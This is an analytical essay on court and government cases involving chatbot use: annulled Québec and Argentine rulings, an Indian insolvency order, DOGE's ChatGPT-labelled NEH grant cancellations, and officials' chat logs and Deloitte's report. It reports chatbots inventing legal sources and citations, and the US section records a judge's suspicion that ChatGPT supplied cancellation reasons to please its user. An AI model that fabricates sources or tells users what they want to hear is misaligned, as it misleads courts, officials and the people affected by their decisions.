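Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings themselves, which left open whether relying on a chatbot invalidates a decision. Courts in Québec and Argentina have since answered that question differently. In April 2026, a Québec judge annulled an arbitrator's decision because the sources it relied on did not exist. In October 2025, an Argentine appeals court annulled a robbery conviction after finding a chatbot's reply to the trial judge in the ruling, but the province's highest court reversed the annulment five months later.

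### A payment claim and five missing sources

Centre de Santé Osman runs a residence for adults who need care, under contract with a public health authority in Montréal. It signed the contracts in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about C$1,225,000 for the time in between, when it had beds available. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under an agreement between the government and ARIHQ, the association of such residences, Osman then had 90 days to dispute the refusal in writing. ARIHQ sent notice of the dispute in August 2024.

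The parties chose Michel Jeanniot to decide the dispute, from a list of ten arbitrators, who are private decision-makers whose rulings, called awards, bind both sides. After a half-day hearing, Jeanniot dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025 because the notice was too late. ARIHQ and Osman asked a court to annul the award. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) describes what they found when they looked up his sources.

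Jeanniot had supported his own reasoning with five authorities: an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, whose author's name he had misspelt. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases, which Osman filed as exhibits. SOQUIJ, Québec's public legal publisher, confirmed that the arbitration award did not exist. A real decision with a similar reference number concerns a 30-day time limit set by the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited the award for a limit set by contract.

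The health authority argued that the court had to hear an expert before it could find that Jeanniot had used AI. Judge Martin Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court needs only to find a fact more likely than not, and the exhibits showed where the references led. He did not have a prompt or the name of a program, and his judgment records no explanation from Jeanniot. He inferred the use of AI from the false sources, and the inference is strong because all five were false.

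### Why the arbitrator had to do the work himself

In Québec, the losing side cannot appeal an arbitration award, and a court may annul one only on grounds listed in the Code of Civil Procedure, without reconsidering who should have won. ARIHQ and Osman argued first that the 90-day limit illegally shortened the three years the law allows for such a claim. Sheehan rejected this because a mistake of law is not a ground for annulment. He also pointed to a real Court of Appeal decision upholding a 120-day notice rule in a building contract. Jeanniot's conclusion was therefore defensible, although an arbitrator in a similar dispute had decided the other way.

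The health authority also pointed out that using AI is not a listed ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but the list does include failure to follow the agreed procedure, and he held that this procedure required the chosen arbitrator to make the decision himself. Lawyers know this principle by the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone given a power by others may not pass it on without their permission.

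Sheehan gave several reasons for applying the maxim to the writing of an award as well as its result. The parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and integrity. They also have a right to be heard, which means little if the person who heard them is not the one who decides. An arbitrator who has begun deliberating must not discuss the case with outsiders, and typing its details into a chatbot may break that secrecy. Finally, writing reasons tests the decision. Sheehan quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

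This last reason answers the best defence available to Jeanniot, that he made up his mind after the hearing and used a chatbot only to find supporting cases, much as Padilla said he had done in Colombia. If Jeanniot had tried to read those cases, he would have found that none of them existed and might have reconsidered. Sheehan considered it reasonable for a party to believe this.

He concluded that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (translated in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). The word "part" is important because the false sources show that Jeanniot did not check his reasons, but do not show that a chatbot chose the winner.

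Sheehan could annul the award for delegation only if the breach was serious. He had to weigh its nature, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and how far it affected the award. Because the only sources supporting Jeanniot's own reasoning were false, Sheehan found that the breach had probably affected the award significantly. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who may still find that ARIHQ's notice came too late.

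### Awards with genuine citations

Sheehan wrote that an award might stand if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor point. He also left open what should happen in an ordinary appeal or a review of an official's decision, where a court can examine the result itself and may uphold it despite a flawed procedure.

He did not have to decide what happens when a chatbot drafts an award and every citation is real. On his reasoning, the arbitrator would still have delegated the drafting. But the losing party would struggle to show that this had affected the outcome, and would probably never learn of it. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary for arbitration lawyers, argues that AI drafting would not in itself have justified annulment if Jeanniot had verified his sources. That is plausible, though Sheehan said only that such cases "could" end differently. If the commentary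 is right, an arbitrator can let a chatbot do most of the reasoning as long as he checks the citations.

The health authority had compared the award to immigration decisions that Canada's Federal Court upheld even though officers had used software called Chinook. Sheehan found the comparison unhelpful. Chinook displays application data in a spreadsheet and, according to the immigration department, contains no AI. There was also evidence in those cases that an officer had made the decision, and the health authority could not offer such evidence for Jeanniot.

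According to Wolters Kluwer, the ruling is apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. It may influence courts elsewhere because the ground Sheehan used closely follows the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards.

### A chatbot's reply in an Argentine conviction

In the Argentine case, the evidence of chatbot use was in the judgment itself. On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The main evidence against him was footage from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer said he recognised Payalef in it, and an expert found a strong resemblance, although the images were too poor for a comparison based on measurements. Payalef's witnesses said he had been working in another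 town.

His lawyer challenged the footage and the expert's report. Richeri rejected these challenges in section IV of his judgment, just below a line that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The defence had not complained about AI. The three appeals judges noticed the line while reviewing Richeri's answer to the challenges, and on 15 October 2025 they annulled the conviction on their own initiative. Each judge wrote a separate opinion in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025).

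Judge Carina Estefanía thought Richeri had probably delegated the decision to the chatbot. He had not recorded using it, so neither the parties nor the appeals court could follow how he had reached his conclusions. She acknowledged that nobody would have discovered that he had used it without the leftover line.

Judge Martín Zacchino did not think the line was enough by itself, because the province allows judges to use such tools under the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). These directives require human control, checking and the protection of personal data, and they forbid judges to delegate decisions to a program. Zacchino also considered whether a member of staff had written the line, which he would have thought more serious. But Richeri had no such staff, and the wording was in the "neutral"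 Spanish typical of chatbots. (An Argentine would normally write *tenés* for "you have", and the line has *tienes*.)

Judge Hernán Dal Verme thought that the request might have been meant to improve the wording, hide borrowed sources or delegate the work outright, and that the court could not tell which. He also asked whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier convictions and whether this had biased its answer. All three judges concluded that section IV did not count as proper reasons because nobody could establish where its arguments came from.

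The evidence that Richeri let the chatbot decide is weak. "Re-edited" implies that a text already existed, and he had announced at the end of the trial, before issuing his written reasons, that he had dealt with both challenges. There is much stronger evidence that he checked the text badly. He signed it with the chatbot's line still in it, and Section IV says the footage was "presented and reproduced", although Zacchino noted that the prosecution never played it at the trial. That mistake matters more than the leftover line because it concerns the central evidence against Payalef.

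The appeals court ordered a new trial before another judge and barred the prosecutors from using the retrial to show the footage they had left out. It also referred Richeri's conduct to the province's highest court, which opened an ethics investigation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*.

### Why Chubut's highest court reversed the annulment

The prosecutors appealed and won on 13 March 2026. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, five judges of the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut held that a court may annul a judgment only if an error substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party specific harm. Being unable to reconstruct how a judge wrote a ruling does not meet either condition. The directives on AI are binding, and breaking them may be a disciplinary matter, but a breach does not automatically invalidate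 a judgment.

The court mainly argued that an appeal reviews the judge's written reasons, not how the judge reached them. Judges consult books, colleagues and earlier rulings without listing them all, and their deliberations are secret. The court wrote that judges would lose some of their independence if they had to account for everything they had read or rejected. Colombia's T-323 ruling, by contrast, requires judges to tell the parties when they have used AI.

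In Québec, the secrecy of deliberations is a reason for an arbitrator to keep a chatbot out of the case. In Chubut, Sheehan invoked that secrecy to protect a judge from having to say that he had used one.

The Chubut court is right that a judgment with sound, checkable reasons should not be annulled because of a stray line. Annulling every ruling with signs of AI would also encourage judges to hide their use more carefully. But the court's argument holds only if readers can check the reasons, and Richeri's chatbot had produced a version "without citations". The court also concluded that there was no specific harm, but it did not discuss the false statement about the footage.

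Payalef may still benefit from that mistake. The reversal sent his case back to the Esquel appeals court without confirming his conviction, and new judges there were to consider his original complaints. His lawyer had already objected at the first appeal hearing that the prosecution had not shown the footage.

### The Indian insolvency order

India's Supreme Court has gone further than Sheehan. In July 2026 it set aside an insolvency order over invented precedents and barred courts from asking whether the false material made a difference.

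The case began when Jammu and Kashmir Bank asked a tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. The tribunal agreed in August 2024. An appeals tribunal upheld the order in September 2025 and repeated six of the precedents it cited without noticing anything wrong. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, then appealed to the Supreme Court, where her lawyer said that the precedents were fake and "probably AI-generated".

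The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) describes how the judges checked all six cited cases themselves. Three did not exist. The other three were real judgments, one of them cited under the wrong name, but none contained the paragraphs attributed to it. The bank swore that the cases came from the tribunal's own research and that its lawyers had not cited them.

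The court treated the use of AI as a fact, although it mentioned no admission, program or prompt in its ruling. As in Québec, the evidence was the false citations. The court declared that a ruling based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and that judges must set it aside even if only "an iota" of false material entered the decision-making. The case went back to the Mumbai tribunal for a new decision, preferably within two weeks. The Supreme Court expressed no view on who should win and said that its ruling did not affect the rightful use of AI.

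The "iota" rule contradicts the approach of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which had let the Vijayawada order stand. The new rule is easy to apply, but like Mixon's proposal to reverse every such decision, it can force a case to start over because of one harmless citation. Sheehan's test would avoid such restarts.

### Chatbots and law clerks

In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) asks why the law should treat a chatbot's draft differently from the clerks' drafts that judges have long signed. He criticises the Esquel court and Colombia's constitutional court for relying on the guarantee of a natural judge without addressing this objection.

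He examines three possible differences: a clerk is a court employee, bound by confidentiality and subject to discipline; a clerk knows the case file; and the judge supervises the clerk's work. He finds none of them decisive on its own. Judges also borrow arguments from textbooks, to which court discipline doesn't apply. Clerks make mistakes despite knowing the file, and some judges sign their clerks' drafts unread. The point about the file is even weaker now, because a user can give a chatbot the documents, as Aarons did with his trial transcript in New Mexico.

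Other scholars reply that a clerk understands the case, while a chatbot only generates plausible text. Giammalva Bonfigli accepts that this may be true but doubts that it settles the legal question. The law requires the judge who signs to answer for the reasoning, but does not require the drafter to understand it. For him, a chatbot's lack of understanding matters because it makes errors more likely and harder to spot. He concludes that the test should be whether others can verify that the judge critically checked the draft, no matter who or what wrote it.

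The rule against delegation already applies to clerks. Sheehan allowed arbitrators to use clerks and research assistants, provided that the arbitrator alone remains responsible for the drafting. Chubut's code of criminal procedure invalidates judicial acts that a judge delegates to subordinates. The objection therefore counts against the claim that a chatbot's draft is always an unlawful delegation. It does not help Jeanniot, because an arbitrator who signed a clerk's draft with five invented authorities would have failed in the same duty.

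Relying on a clerk still differs in practice from relying on a chatbot, because a judge can ask the clerk, who risks her job if she lies, which cases she read and why she rejected an argument. Questioning a chatbot offers no such assurance, as Schwartz found when he asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*. A saved conversation would be better evidence of what the chatbot contributed, but the judges in Québec and Esquel did not have one.

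## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

A US lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants produced a record of what a chatbot had contributed, because the government had to hand over a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers for each grant. In March 2025, an official had used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants that scholars, museums and libraries had already won. ChatGPT sorted the grants by whether they related to DEI, the subject of the Mississippi law that Wingate had blocked, but did not draft a decision or invent a source. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that April. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026.

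### The agency and the two men from DOGE

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. According to McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, outside experts normally assess a proposal first, and NEH staff then make a recommendation. The proposal then goes to a council of the chair and 26 private citizens before the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The NEH almost never terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

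President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order in January 2025, as part of the president's office. Formally, its staff only advise the heads of agencies. DOGE sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects.

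Trump had told agencies to end grants connected with DEI as far as the law allowed. In response, NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Fox and Cavanaugh met NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025 and received the ratings the next day.

### What Fox asked ChatGPT

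Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and had listed grants as "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to find grounds for cancelling grants that NEH's staff had rated N/A.

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued, has published a list of the evidence. According to ACLS, Fox gave ChatGPT short summaries of 1,162 grants from NEH's spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the experts' reviews or the projects' websites. With each summary, Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by an explanation.

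The prompt was poorly designed. It asked whether projects "relate at all" to DEI, so a passing mention of culture or community could be enough for a yes. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He also did not ask what a project was mainly about, and the 120-character limit on answers left little room to express doubt.

ChatGPT did not reliably follow even the simple instructions. It answered yes, in about 180 characters, for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. Its explanation summarised the project without mentioning any social group or inequality, and ended with "#DEI".

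McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to satisfy him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT answered no for some grants, such as one for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. The question was vague and required little for a yes, which is enough to explain most of the results.

### One grant, step by step

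The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise deteriorating tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT labelled the grant DEI, writing that preserving historical recordings and making them accessible "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage".

The argument links preservation to access, and access to inclusion. By that reasoning, nearly every archive and library in the country would relate to DEI. McMahon pointed out that the concerts included many performances of John Philip Sousa's patriotic marches.

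Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", and the orchestra lost its grant. Anyone who read only that column would have seen a yes and a plausible sentence, with no sign that ChatGPT had written it or that nobody had opened the application.

DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, largely for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. These projects also preserve and share cultural heritage, so the stated reason for cancelling the Boston grant does not explain why they survived. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, could not explain some of the choices either. When lawyers asked why DOGE had kept a grant for 200 encyclopedia entries on Revolutionary-era Virginia, he did not know.

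### From the spreadsheet to 1,400 terminations

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he labelled as DEI every grant that staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and 1,057 of the cancelled grants, roughly 72%, carried the DEI label. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled the others because they dated from the Biden administration. The 72% reflects both the staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers, and McMahon does not say how many times ChatGPT answered yes.

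McDonald did not know, when he received the list, that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he told Fox that where the explanation showed no DEI component, there was "no justification" for cancelling the funding. He later agreed under oath that ChatGPT had mischaracterised a Minnesota project to digitise old books with movable flaps.

But in the same email, McDonald conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Telling McDonald about ChatGPT would probably not have saved the grants, since he had already spotted the bad explanations and lost the argument.

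DOGE sent the termination letters from 1 to 3 April, using an email address outside NEH. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, and its staff typed his signature.

### What the court decided

Government lawyers defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out Trump's directives and reduce spending, as Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. They also argued that McMahon could not hear the case, because a dispute over grant money is a contract claim for the Court of Federal Claims. She disagreed, since the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, and did not ask her to order payment. She then ruled for them on four points:

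1. DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH's funding to its chair, and no law gave any to DOGE. This did not depend on ChatGPT. The result would have been the same if Fox and Cavanaugh had carefully read every application. In Québec, the right person had handed over part of his job, while here the wrong people made the decision.

2. Cancelling grants because of DEI violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government can choose its own message, but NEH pays for scholars to express theirs, so officials may not withdraw a grant because they dislike its viewpoint. ChatGPT's answers were central evidence. DOGE had also said as much in public, in a post promising future grants for "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

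3. Cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them also violated the First Amendment, as discrimination by perceived political association. ChatGPT played no part in this ruling.

4. DOGE had denied equal protection by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as grounds for cancellation. This ruling depended most on ChatGPT, although Fox's search words supported it too. In hundreds of cases, McMahon found, ChatGPT had answered yes solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. It said yes to discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no to the West Texas veterans' programme.

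Under McMahon's free-speech ruling, the cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had labelled every grant correctly. McMahon held that protection depended on how the government perceived a project, so the Boston Pops tapes had the same protection as a project that really did promote DEI.

The judge did not decide whether this method of cancelling grants in bulk was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The Authors Guild and several grantees had argued that it was, but recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim. The case therefore does not settle whether an official with proper authority and a lawful criterion may rely on a chatbot's one-line answers.

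### Who was responsible for the labels

McMahon summarised the government's position as being that ChatGPT, not the government, did any sorting by viewpoint. The words she quotes from the government's brief are milder, describing ChatGPT as a way for Fox to bring out how a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

She compared the argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. She added that every lawyer punished for invented citations could have offered the same excuse, but most had accepted their punishment.

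Fox also undermined the excuse by testifying that he agreed with the labels. One cancelled grant would have paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox said ChatGPT was right to call it DEI because "it's focused on a singular race." He also defended the label on a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust.

McMahon could have relied only on the point that an official who endorses a chatbot's reasons under oath has plainly made them his own, but she stated a broader rule. When the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Under that rule, an official who pastes in the answers without reading them is just as responsible as Fox.

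That is the right rule for responsibility, because otherwise officials could protect themselves by checking less. It may be harder to apply when the discrimination is hidden. Fox's spreadsheet openly listed race and sex as reasons, but if an official asks a neutral question and gets only a yes or no, nobody may be able to tell whether race influenced the answer. When a policy looks neutral, plaintiffs generally have to prove a discriminatory purpose, which is difficult if even the user does not know how the chatbot reached its answer.

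### How the lawsuits exposed the use of ChatGPT

In the version of the cancellation letter that McMahon quotes, DOGE told grantees under McDonald's name that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The letter also claimed that each grant materially failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had checked whether that was true. It did not mention DEI, DOGE's role or ChatGPT, so grantees did not know there was a label to dispute. NEH's chief information officer told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

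ACLS and two other scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and seven grantees sued eleven days later. A court reviewing an agency's decision usually works from the administrative record, which the agency itself compiles from the material its officials considered. The government produced 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. When McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025, she had no evidence about ChatGPT.

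In December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered discovery that included DOGE's files. On 16 January 2026 the government handed over about 3,700 documents, which first revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. It withheld others, mainly as confidential legal communications or internal deliberations. McMahon's *Opinion and Order* (2026) of 5 February overruled its objections to releasing all 96 documents still in dispute. In one of them, NEH's leaders acknowledged to DOGE that some grants had received no individual analysis.

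The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath in late January. The spreadsheet had already shown Fox's questions and ChatGPT's answers. The testimony added that Fox did not know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI, that he had done nothing to prevent racial discrimination, and that McDonald had not known about the chatbot.

The plaintiffs then put videos of the testimony on YouTube, and the government asked McMahon to have them removed. She first ordered the plaintiffs to take them down, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. On 23 March she let the plaintiffs republish them because the videos showed public officials discussing their official work and the government had not identified a specific, serious harm.

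Discovery was effective here, but it took more than eight months from the first lawsuit to the January documents. It also required national associations with lawyers, a judge who kept enforcing her orders, and an official who had saved the chatbot's answers. A single scholar who had lost a $60,000 grant would have struggled to do the same. A records request might also have failed, since the government maintains that the freedom-of-information law does not cover DOGE.

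### The deleted Signal messages

McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some messages are permanently lost. McDonald testified that he had set his to disappear after "a matter of days", according to the Clearinghouse. Cavanaugh had used the app to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants. In February 2026 ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalise the government and to presume that the lost messages would have damaged the government's case.

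She refused both requests in her May ruling. A federal court can make that presumption only if someone meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, and even serious carelessness is not enough. She criticised the officials' record-keeping but found no proof of such intent. She also found that the loss had not harmed the plaintiffs, because they had won without the messages.

McMahon relied partly on testimony that Signal was used for logistics and short updates, while the real work happened by email and on official phones. That testimony may be true, but it came from the people who had failed to keep the messages. If Fox had also deleted his spreadsheet, the plaintiffs could have shown harm, but they would still have had to prove intent to get the presumption they wanted.

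### The appeal and the money

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from using the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay anyone, because a demand for payment might belong in the Court of Federal Claims. By 30 June NEH had begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

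The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August. ACLS (2026) urged grantees to file their reinstatement papers by 13 July anyway, since the ruling still applied during the appeal. In August McMahon set aside 2.5% of the payments for possible lawyers' fees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%. It is unclear how much money grantees have received.

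The government's best argument on appeal may be that the case belonged in a different court. In a 2025 dispute over health research grants, the Supreme Court temporarily let the government keep its cancellations in force. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought the trial court probably had no power to rule on the cancellations. McMahon reasoned that the Supreme Court's order did not cover constitutional claims like those before her. If the appeals court disagrees, it could overturn her decision without considering the use of ChatGPT.

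Even a final victory would come too late for some projects. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had won a $60,000 grant to write a book about a 1962 temple theft. She said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university. The grant was to run until 30 April 2026, a week before McMahon's ruling.

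## Ministers, police and public servants: how their chatbot use came to light

It took a lawsuit and a persistent judge to get Justin Fox's ChatGPT answers from the US government. Other officials' chatbot use has come to light more easily, through a records request, an interview, a reader who looked up a footnote, or a camera that happened to be running. Of these, only the records requests produced whole conversations.

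### Records requests

In January 2025 someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, the minister who ran the department. Kyle had said publicly that he used the chatbot in his job. The department's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records its refusal. The history mixed private questions with official ones, and only the official ones fell under the freedom-of-information law. Separating them in the exported data file would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work, the limit beyond which a central department may refuse a request. The department suggested that the requester ask instead for a plain-text copy of the prompts and replies from Kyle's official role.

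A request in those words arrived the same day, and a month later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released the text as *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). It contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, which of them had the most listeners, what digital inclusion means (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply. The question closest to policy was why small businesses in the UK were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, among them a lack of government support, and suggested grants and training programmes. The release does not show whether Kyle used the answer.

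New Scientist made Kyle's exchange with ChatGPT public, and critics attacked him for it, though most of his questions are ones that people type into a search engine. The released records have no dates, and outsiders cannot check how the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology separated official questions from private ones. When later asked about its other ministers, the department replied that none had used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

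People began making such requests soon after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT chat history*, Terse (2023) asked for every ChatGPT session that Seattle police employees had held on city-owned devices since March of that year. Her request would not have covered sessions on private phones.

The broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS later got much more in the same state, receiving thousands of pages after they asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of chat logs (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully. Seattle was still sending its logs in instalments when the story appeared in August 2025.

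In most of the logs, staff use ChatGPT for mundane tasks such as debugging code or softening the tone of an email, but it also wrote text for letters that two mayors sent. Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, sent the state a letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe that wanted to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Her assistant had asked ChatGPT to write the letter and add some facts about violence in Native communities. About half the sentences in the final version matched the chatbot's, wholly or in part. In Everett, Mayor Cassie Franklin urged a congressman to support a bill on police drones in a letter that ChatGPT had written from a three-sentence prompt. Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her they used ChatGPT.

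Everett had told its staff in July 2024 to label AI-generated material that they released to the public for policy decisions. The reporters found no label on anything they reviewed.

The logs contain some evidence that people checked ChatGPT's work, which is rare in a finished document. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist. It summarised 29 public comments on Everett's development plan as worried about rapid growth, and a staff member who had read them replied that they mostly supported more housing. Users caught all these errors, and the published plan appears to be accurate although it includes long passages by ChatGPT. This is better evidence of careful review than a mayor's assurance. Still, readers of a log can identify only the errors that somebody objected to, because a missed error looks just like a correct answer.

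One set of logs led Bellingham to investigate an employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour a particular company for a city contract, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*.

### The Swedish prime minister's interview

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, himself told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used chatbots. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, reports that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for "a second opinion". He asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite.

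Critics replied that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that he might base decisions on false answers, or that sensitive information would end up on American servers and in the training data of later models. His press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that they served as a sounding board.

Prime ministers have always taken advice from people nobody elected, so the complaint about elections is weak. But human advisers can be identified, and their advice often leaves a memo behind. Nobody outside Kristersson's office knows what he asked or what the chatbots answered. Samuelsson's reply covered only security, and incompletely. A request for the best arguments against a policy contains no secret, but it shows the company running the chatbot what the government is considering.

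Other politicians have openly described how they use AI and how they limit that use. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish member of the UK parliament, wrote in a newspaper column that he uses it for speeches but chooses the subject and evidence himself and checks the result. In Sweden, a different objection arose in 2024, over the workload AI can create for others. The opposition politician Olle Thorell used ChatGPT to write 180 parliamentary questions in a few minutes, and ministers' staff, who have to answer such questions by a deadline, needed far longer to respond.

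### References that did not exist

The consulting firm Deloitte volunteered nothing about its use of AI until a journalist called its client, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind its penalties for jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that a researcher noticed that some of the report's sources looked invented.

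Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that the journalist asked about four of the report's sources on 22 August. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The third, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, could not be found. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under a false title. Deloitte had used it to justify a way of designing software, but according to the journalist, it argued against excessive conditions on benefits.

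Deloitte explained itself on 2 September in a letter that the Department of Finance has released. The client had agreed to one use of AI, which was to analyse computer code with ChatGPT-based tools on the client's own cloud service. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house chatbot, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". They had reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

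This explains the wrong title better than it explains the books that do not exist. Deloitte wrote that its staff had also given the tool the complete list of sources, which should have left no gaps to fill with invented books. Either the list was incomplete, or the chatbot changed genuine entries, or the false titles were already there. The released letters do not include the list or the prompts.

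Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that its client, the employment department, knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on 8 September that the firm had "at no point" attributed them to AI, and asked it to correct the statement. By then Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw demanded that the firm return its final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid and that the original contract was worth about A$440,000, which makes the refund about 22% of the total.

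The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) argues that the refund was too small. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That is plausible for the analysis of the code, which does not depend on academic literature, but less plausible for any legal argument that relied on the false sources.

The corrections took longer than the refund. Deloitte sent a new version on 26 September, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described as containing "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte wrote in its covering letter that the methodology section now recorded the agreed use of AI on the code. It mentioned no such addition for the citations, where undisclosed use had caused the problems. On 3 February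 2026 the department replaced the report again, with further corrections.

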